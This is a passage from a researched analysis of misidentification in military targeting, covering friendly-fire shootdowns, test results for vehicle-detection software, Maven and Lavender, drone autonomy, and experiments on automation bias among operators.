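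On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit fired two missiles less than a minute apart. Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. A Guards commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

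According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport then appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, could not reach his command centre, and fired without permission. On this account, the radar worked and the false bearing was due to human error. However, Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, found the explanation incomplete. A Canadian forensic team concluded in 2021 that the shooting was not premeditated, but it blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open while they expected an attack.

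### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Gettysburg belongs to the same class as Vincennes, and Texas Standard noted that it had the latest version of Aegis. The Navy's 152-page investigation, released a year later, found that much of the equipment was not working, so it does not support reading the incident as a repeat of 1988, when people misused a working system.

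That day, the carrier's aircraft had struck the Houthi movement in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Navy expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Gettysburg's captain was surprised by the change and called his superiors about it. Later, as the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People aboard Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, but two jets were still in the air, labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

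The first jet was a tanker on its approach to the carrier, so it was flying towards the ships as a missile would. The crew of the Gettysburg mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile and fired an SM-2 missile at it. The two aviators saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. About a minute later the ship fired at the second jet, whose pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire. Nobody died, and according to Fortune (2024) one aviator had minor injuries.

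The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the technical faults. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently in several ways, and the people on duty did not know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been degraded for weeks and, according to Air Force Times, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

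The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. The ship had operated with the rest of its group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strike. The officer in charge of the watch also had time to intervene, but gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice that something was wrong, after seeing friendly symbols on tracks that the ship had identified as a cruise missile.

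In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the paragraph on Gettysburg blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or software. A researcher who coded accidents from official summaries would classify this one as human error and miss the part that equipment and software played.

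### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The largest recent case seems to have involved a human pilot and no automatic classification. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake, but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

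A day later, unnamed people familiar with the episode told reporters that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said a single pilot launched three missiles at the three US F-15s while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Reuters could not independently confirm this account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Without these later reports, many readers would have assumed a ground battery was responsible, and because Kuwait operates Patriot, the case could easily have entered the literature as another Patriot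 failure.

Later reporting gives the same account. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, from June 2026, also relies on unnamed sources. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that by September the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, was counting the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Central Command does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. It is well established that friendly fire destroyed the aircraft, and a Kuwaiti pilot probably fired, but why he fired is unknown.

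A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the incident perplexed him. A pilot on air defence first sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and, if no friendly code comes back, flies closer to look. The F-15Es may or may not have had their IFF on. Because all six people ejected safely, the former pilot guessed that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. The attacker would then have been fairly close, and F-15Es look little like anything Iran flies. Kuwait's forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

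A similar loss remains unresolved. A US F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is thought to have hit it. Iran's military headquarters also blamed a second F-16. Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reported that Central Command said only that it was investigating, and that President Trump mentioned a possible mechanical fault. Until an inquiry reports its findings, the loss cannot be used as evidence about any kind of identification error.

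### Which causes recur, and which belong to automation

Almost everyone who fired in these cases expected an attack, usually with good reason. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight, the Iranian unit was waiting for American retaliation, and the Gettysburg had been under fire hours earlier. Such crews are right to think that an unknown aircraft is more likely to be hostile than on a quiet day. But battles also put more friendly aircraft in the air. The Tornado and the Gettysburg's two targets were all returning when the defenders were most alert, so the share of friendly aircraft was rising just as crews assumed it was low.

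A missing or misread IFF reply is another recurring problem. The Patriot computer counted the lack of a reply towards a hostile classification, although it is weak evidence of hostility. The Tornado's crew and the people on watch aboard Gettysburg did not know that their own equipment was broken, so they did not respond to the fault.

Because of poor data links, the Patriot battery, the Iranian launcher and the Gettysburg got no help from others who might have recognized the aircraft. Time pressure also contributed, but it explains less than it first appears to. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have used more of the minute it had, and the Vincennes had correct data on its screens for several minutes. More time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target might be harmless.

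All four of these causes can occur without automation. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters' IFF had partly failed, the radar plane crew responsible for tracking them did not identify them, and the pilots flew past to look and mistook them for Russian-built Hinds. No computer had classified the helicopters as hostile. If the press reports are right, the 2026 incident in Kuwait was another such case.

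These cases can't show how much each cause raises the risk, because nobody investigates when a nervous crew with bad radios and a broken IFF set holds fire. The Defense Science Board's figures show that poor IFF was common in 2003 but mistaken shootdowns were rare.

Automation added a narrower set of problems. In both Patriot shootdowns, a computer made the first wrong identification. In the Tornado case, it applied rules that people had written long before for other enemies. Crews had been trained to trust those classifications, which weakened the human check, and there is also experimental evidence of this problem. Unlike one crew's mistakes, a software fault can also affect many ships. A senior US Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem on Gettysburg "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Any of the more than 30 American warships that had fought in the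 region might have had it. Officials also said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy can install a corrected program on every ship, but it has to retrain crews one at a time.

For premise 1, the Patriot cases are enough to show that a fielded machine can misidentify a friendly aircraft as a missile. They are much weaker evidence about weapons that fire on their own, because a person decided to shoot at the Tornado, both airliners, Gettysburg's jets and apparently the F-15Es. The only possible exception is the F/A-18 of 2003, and the report that would settle the question is still classified.

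## How often targeting software misclassifies

Engineers had written down the criteria by which Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, so the Board of Inquiry could read them afterwards and see that they were too broad. Most software that picks out targets in images today learns its criteria from examples and stores them only as millions of numbers, which investigators can't read as they could Patriot's criteria. To find out how often such software errs, testers have to run it on images whose contents they already know, and the error rate they measure depends heavily on which images they choose.

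### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. A learned classifier multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers of the same kind, until it has one score for each class on a fixed list. During training, developers feed it labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights again and again so that the correct class scores higher. The last step turns the scores into percentages, usually with a formula called softmax:

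confidence in one class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose the list is tank, truck and bus, and an image gets scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The software divides 54.6 by 64.7 and reports "tank" with 84 percent confidence.

These percentages add up to 100 across the list, so the software has to label a combine harvester as a tank, a truck or a bus unless the developers included a class for everything else. The 84 percent reflects how far the tank's score exceeds the other two, and it matches the real probability that the object is a tank only if the scores are well calibrated. A detector also has to locate objects, so it assigns these percentages to many boxes within one image and discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold.

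Other kinds of data go through similar steps. For radar, the input is the strength and timing of echoes. For a person's behaviour, it might be a list of facts, such as how often he changes his phone.

The learned criteria only have to work on the training images. If most of the tanks in those images have a visible gun barrel and stand in mud, the weights may depend on the barrel and the mud, and the software will then do badly on a tank with neither. Foliage and nets obscure a vehicle's outline, fog and smoke reduce contrast, and a tank seen from directly above has no side profile.

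Decoys cause a different problem. An inflatable tank with the right outline looks like a real tank in a photograph, so the software labels it as one. More training on photographs of tanks would not help much, but an infrared camera might, because a real engine gives off heat.

An enemy who knows the model's weights can also use them to deceive it. Training changes the weights to raise the score of the correct class, and the same mathematics can be used to compute a paint pattern that lowers that score. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested such patterns on vehicles at several distances and in several kinds of weather. Distance blurred the patterns, and fog and rain obscured them, so conditions that make detection harder also weaken this kind of deception.

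### Recent tests on military vehicles

The clearest recent measurement of how camouflage affects detection comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute that works on defence. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on seven of those types. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 images without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 images with it.

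These scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if the label is right and the software's box overlaps the true one closely enough. As testers lower the confidence threshold, the detector finds more vehicles but also makes more false detections. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over that range, and mean average precision is the mean of those averages across all classes. A score of 56.8 therefore does not mean the detector identified 57 percent of the vehicles.

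Stein and colleagues also tried to prepare the detector for camouflage it had not been trained on. They used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training images and, for comparison, covered parts of the vehicles with plain black bars.

| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, without camouflage | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
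| A quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| A quarter with artificial camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Artificial foliage recovered most of the score lost to real foliage. Multi-spectral camouflage is designed to work against infrared and other sensors as well as the eye. The editing software could not imitate it well, and the imitations lowered the score by about 4.5 points, although results varied by several points between runs. When the researchers adjusted the software with 14 examples of the real covering and used more of its output, the score rose to 79.8. Developers can thus prepare a detector for a disguise if they have at least a few pictures of it, but an enemy who invents a new disguise has an advantage until those pictures exist.

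The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were generally visible. The hard part was telling similar vehicles apart, since six of the seven types have a turret, a barrel and tracks. The overall score counts all of these mistakes equally, but some matter far more than others to someone deciding whether to fire. Labelling an American M1A2 tank as a German Leopard 2 would rarely matter, but labelling a Leopard 2 as a Russian T-90 could lead to friendly fire.

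*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), by a second TNO team, tested a general-purpose image model with no special military training on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had to name the kind of vehicle, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, and the researchers link the differences to video quality. A single average would hide the poor result on the third video. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the pictures were already cropped to vehicles and the model could not mistake another object, such as a shed, for one.

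*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well freely available detectors find vehicles. The team ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames containing about 10,700 marked people and vehicles. The frames came from 80 videos that researchers from several European defence companies and institutes had filmed in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees partly hiding some objects. The footage was private, so no public model could have trained on it.

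The best detector scored only 29.3, even under a lenient rule that required its box to overlap the true one by half. Under a stricter rule, several detectors scored above 50 on large objects, but none scored above 10 on small objects (under about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9.

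Some of this poor performance would hardly matter in the field. For example, the correct bounding boxes included gun barrels, but a detector trained on cars tended to leave the barrel out, so a successful detection could count as a failure. But the team made the test too easy by merging tanks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class, which meant a detector could get a perfect score without distinguishing a tank from a car.

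None of these detectors is a fielded weapon, and armed forces have secret images that would probably improve the results. The tests are better evidence of how much performance falls when conditions change than of the error rate of any system in service. They also provide little evidence about false alarms involving civilians. The camouflage test used only military vehicles, so it can't show how often the detector would mistake a tractor under a net for a howitzer.

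More testing will not eliminate misclassification, because nobody can test every combination of vehicle, weather, angle and background. Alblas and colleagues tried using a second AI model to group a classifier's results by the surroundings in each image, so that engineers could spot a common cause behind many errors. This worked fairly well on photographs of dogs with artificial snow and blur added. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and they concluded that the method could not yet replace human inspection.

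### A general's warning about confident errors

No military appears to have published how often a targeting classifier in service labels harmless objects as targets, or both a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate for one at the same threshold. The available figures come from officials' remarks, press reports and anonymous officers, and each measures something different.

In December 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental missile-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine relayed the report that month. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost straight above, and was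 right about 25 percent of the time. According to Simpson, its confidence in its answers was still 90 percent.

A confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right, but the actual odds were 1 to 3, so the program overstated them by a factor of 27. If "right" meant the share of its detections that were correct, a battery that fired only when confidence was above 50 percent, or even 80 percent, would have fired at a real missile only one time in four.

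Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he wanted the Air Force to keep developing such programs. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator cited by Defense One, calls this kind of failure brittleness, which means that a program can't cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Military programs are especially prone to it because armed forces can't photograph Chinese missile launchers from every angle, as a car company can with pedestrians. They may have huge amounts of imagery from one viewpoint and hardly any from another.

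The anecdote does not establish an error rate for American targeting software, though it is often repeated as if it did. In the published account, Simpson did not give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once. The test does show that the software's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply, which matters because a crew would naturally use that confidence to decide whether to look again.

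TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes more recent Air Force exercises in which software proposed courses of action to officers, and some of the proposals were bad or nonsensical. These exercises do not update Simpson's figure, because a bad plan for attacking a correctly identified launcher is not a misidentification.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone and satellite imagery for objects of military interest. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the current system. Image-recognition models find potential targets and mark them with yellow boxes on a screen. A person is supposed to check each label and can then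 use the same screen to compare available weapons and order a strike, which makes Maven a decision-support system.

According to 2024 press reports, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* repeats these figures. Press reports from that year also put Maven's accuracy below 30 percent in bad conditions.

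Out of 100 objects, the software would have got 40 wrong and the analysts 16. The wording doesn't make clear whether an error means a missed tank or a tank labelled as a truck. The figures also don't include a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many of the yellow boxes contained harmless objects. Analysts who use Maven might score higher than the 84 percent for analysts alone, or lower if they accept its mistakes.

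The figures are also out of date. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run Maven's image recognition, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has been improving its models' accuracy to match or exceed human detection. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024. Neither gives an accuracy figure. The measure from those exercises was productivity, which doesn't show the rate of misidentification. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

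According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war against Iran. The 40 percent error rate does not imply that 400 of these strikes hit the wrong object, because one US command's version of the system already drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and planners may have chosen many of the Iranian targets long before the war. A test of image recognition also would not detect an outdated record, which is one possible explanation for the strike on the school at Minab.

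### Lavender

The most serious field figure concerns people rather than vehicles. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation +972 Magazine published with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The program had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

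About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists, according to the officers. Ynetnews repeats the Guardian's account of this check, but the Guardian drew on the same interviews, so neither report independently confirms it.

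The sample contained only people Lavender had marked, so the 90 percent is a positive predictive value, and the other 10 percent is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Neither figure measures how many militants Lavender missed. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, chance alone would make any total between about 2,400 and 5,000 plausible.

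Sampling error probably adds less uncertainty than the choice of threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it ran short of targets. A sample taken at one threshold can't show the error rate at a lower one, and the people added by lowering it are likely to include a larger share of civilians. B. also said that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, some of the 90 percent they counted as correct were civilians too.

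The check may also have missed the most common mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A check of whether the named person belonged to Hamas might well confirm that he did, even if someone else was carrying his phone on the night of the attack.

Officers said that after the approval they had to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women. This check caught women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not civilian men. The air force then often bombed the target's home at night. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell to five after a week and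 later rose again.

These limits probably affected the number of deaths more than Lavender's errors did. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose an air force bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and ten of the 100 supposed militants are really civilians. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 people, but the 900 civilians in the real militants' houses would still die because the rules permit it.

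The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must independently verify every target and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

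Part of the disagreement is about what the rules required and what officers did, and both sides could be right about that. But a program that rates people from 1 to 100 is meant to predict who is a militant, so one side must be wrong on this point. Besides its interviews, +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit set the threshold for attack and had used the tool in May 2021, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture is evidence that such software exists, but not of how officers used it after October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

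*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The 10 percent is best treated as several officers' recollection of an internal check. It may well have been the army's working figure, but it is a poor estimate of how many of the people attacked were civilians.

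### Errors passed from one program to the next

The officers said Lavender was the first of several programs. Others linked each marked person to a family home, and one, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when he seemed to have entered it. Another estimated how many civilians were inside. Each program used the previous one's results without testing them, so the programs did not provide independent checks on the same target.

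If every step must be right for the strike to go as planned, the probabilities multiply:

chance that all steps are right = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the chance that a step is right when the earlier ones were. Suppose that Lavender's 90 percent is correct and that, purely for illustration, the location and the civilian count are also right 90 percent of the time. All three would then be right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent of cases. +972 Magazine reports that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time. The 10 percent would not include such a strike if Lavender had the right man.

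The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* makes the broader criticism that armed forces are handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. It is a visual project by AI experts, conflict specialists and storytellers.

Maven may create a new way for errors to pass from one program to another. A former official told the journalist Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites, that large language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. If the image recognition repeatedly labeled milk tankers on one road as missile launchers, a language model could report that launchers regularly use the road. An officer reading that report would see neither the images nor the confidence scores, and the repeated detections would look like corroboration even though they all had the same cause. How often this happens is unknown. A fairly simple remedy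 is to give the officer a way to trace the report back to the images.

### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

Because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, many drones now have software that steers them through the last part of the flight. A Ukrainian pilot who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have done it without the software's guidance. When a pilot selects the target and the software only keeps the drone on course, a misidentification is still the pilot's error.

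Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's description of long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images. In the final phase, their software analyses live video to identify military equipment. The software could choose the wrong object at a distance where a pilot may no longer have a link to stop it.

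According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures, the best known from this war, count hits. They do not measure how often the pilot or software misidentified the target, and they do not separate camouflaged targets from others.

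Better guidance can increase the number of mistaken hits. If 5 percent of the chosen targets are wrong and 15 percent of drones hit, 100 flights produce 0.75 mistaken hits on average. With a hit rate of 75 percent, they produce 3.75. The ratio of mistaken to correct hits stays the same, so there are no extra mistakes if the army flies only enough missions to destroy as many tanks as before.

Developers' own claims are harder to assess. *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes enthusiastic operators but acknowledges that no combat footage had independently verified the drones. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, stressed that such systems need long testing in different battlefield environments. No independent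 investigator appears to have published a count of wrong-target strikes by machine-guided drones in Ukraine. Counting them would be difficult because the drone usually destroys itself along with its camera, and whatever it hit may lie in territory the attacker does not control.

The claim that a drone has already killed people on its own goes back to a 2021 United Nations report on Libya. In it, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo listed "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" among the drones that attacked the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel added that these systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

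The passage is reasonable evidence that a weapon capable of choosing its own targets was present in the fighting, but it does not support the many headlines that reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. It does not identify any particular strike by a Kargu-2 or anyone who died in one. It describes what the drone could do without a link, but gives no evidence that the link was off during an attack. It also says that the drones "remotely engaged" the retreating forces, which could equally describe attacks by a human operator. Even a confirmed autonomous attack would not show whether the software had misidentified its target unless someone also established what the drone had hit and what the software had taken it for.

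## Whether people catch the machine's errors, and whether they make fewer

Armed forces usually answer worries about error-prone targeting software by saying that a person approves each attack. That person adds protection only by noticing when the software is wrong. Psychologists describe two ways people fail at this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

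### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play a drone operator with a robot as adviser. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot replied at random, disagreeing in half the rounds regardless of the right answer.

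On their own, participants were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. They almost never changed their minds when it agreed.

The participants still gave some weight to what they remembered when the robot disagreed with them. The published percentages imply that they reversed about 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their right ones. But most of their first answers were right, so the robot's random disagreements were usually mistaken.

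Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what the participants could have known. The robot told them it was fallible, but nobody told them how often it erred or whether their earlier answers had been correct. Deferring to the robot was reasonable for anyone who thought it probably had the better memory. Participants who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't change. The experiment therefore measures how unsure people respond to advice they cannot test. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and in a second experiment a more humanlike design raised trust only modestly.

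### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

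In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human, and more often still when the adviser was described as well tested. The researchers compare the pattern of over-reliance to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

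For a fair comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
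| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

The paper's main comparison is 3.9 against 9.0 percent. Judging by the number of rounds, those figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. The last row better shows how often people follow a wrong recommendation, though it still includes people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no correct answer to reverse.

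Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is hard to believe as a measure of aversion, because only about half the rounds had correct advice, and the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

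The cadets did better than the public, but the reason is uncertain. The public chose correctly 52 percent of the time between two options, which is close to guessing, so many of them may not have been trying. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped, but say they cannot prove it.

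Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The researchers interpreted this as sensible trust, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In actual use it usually would, though assurances can mislead, as the stated confidence of the US Air Force's missile-recognition program did.

### From volunteers to trained crews

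Because the researchers assigned the machine's advice at random, these experiments show that such advice can cause people to abandon a correct identification. They can't be used to estimate the error rate of a Patriot crew or a targeting cell, because Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to model real target identification and participants' mistakes had no lethal consequences.

The bias could be larger in service. In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before receiving advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first and may never form a separate opinion. Experience may also increase the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Months of justified trust could therefore weaken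 the human check, and experiments of ten rounds would miss this effect. On the other hand, real crews have colleagues, other sensors and much more practice than any volunteer.

People's own accounts of how they treat advice are weaker evidence, because people may not notice that an adviser has swayed them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals.

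Accounts of Patriot crews and Lavender's users suggest that an individual's psychology may also matter less than training and orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures require too much trust in software, senior commanders are at fault, not a biased operator. Tests of volunteers working alone cannot detect such procedures. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that officers spent only seconds on each of Lavender's targets were probably wrong.

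In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, a trained operator could have checked the computer's classification but did not. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives a more detailed account than the Defense Science Board's public summary. A radar plane had reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot classed it as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. If this account is right, the computer fired on its own mistaken classification, and the only human check was the order to switch to "operate" mode.

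Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of the opposite fault. They say the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but the US Navy's inquiry suggests that the crew misread the data.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. People approved a fixed location and launched the missiles at it, so the strike is evidence about decision-support systems and the people who use them rather than about autonomous weapons. Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times, reported that 123 children were killed, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead. Both figures could be right if the second includes adults.

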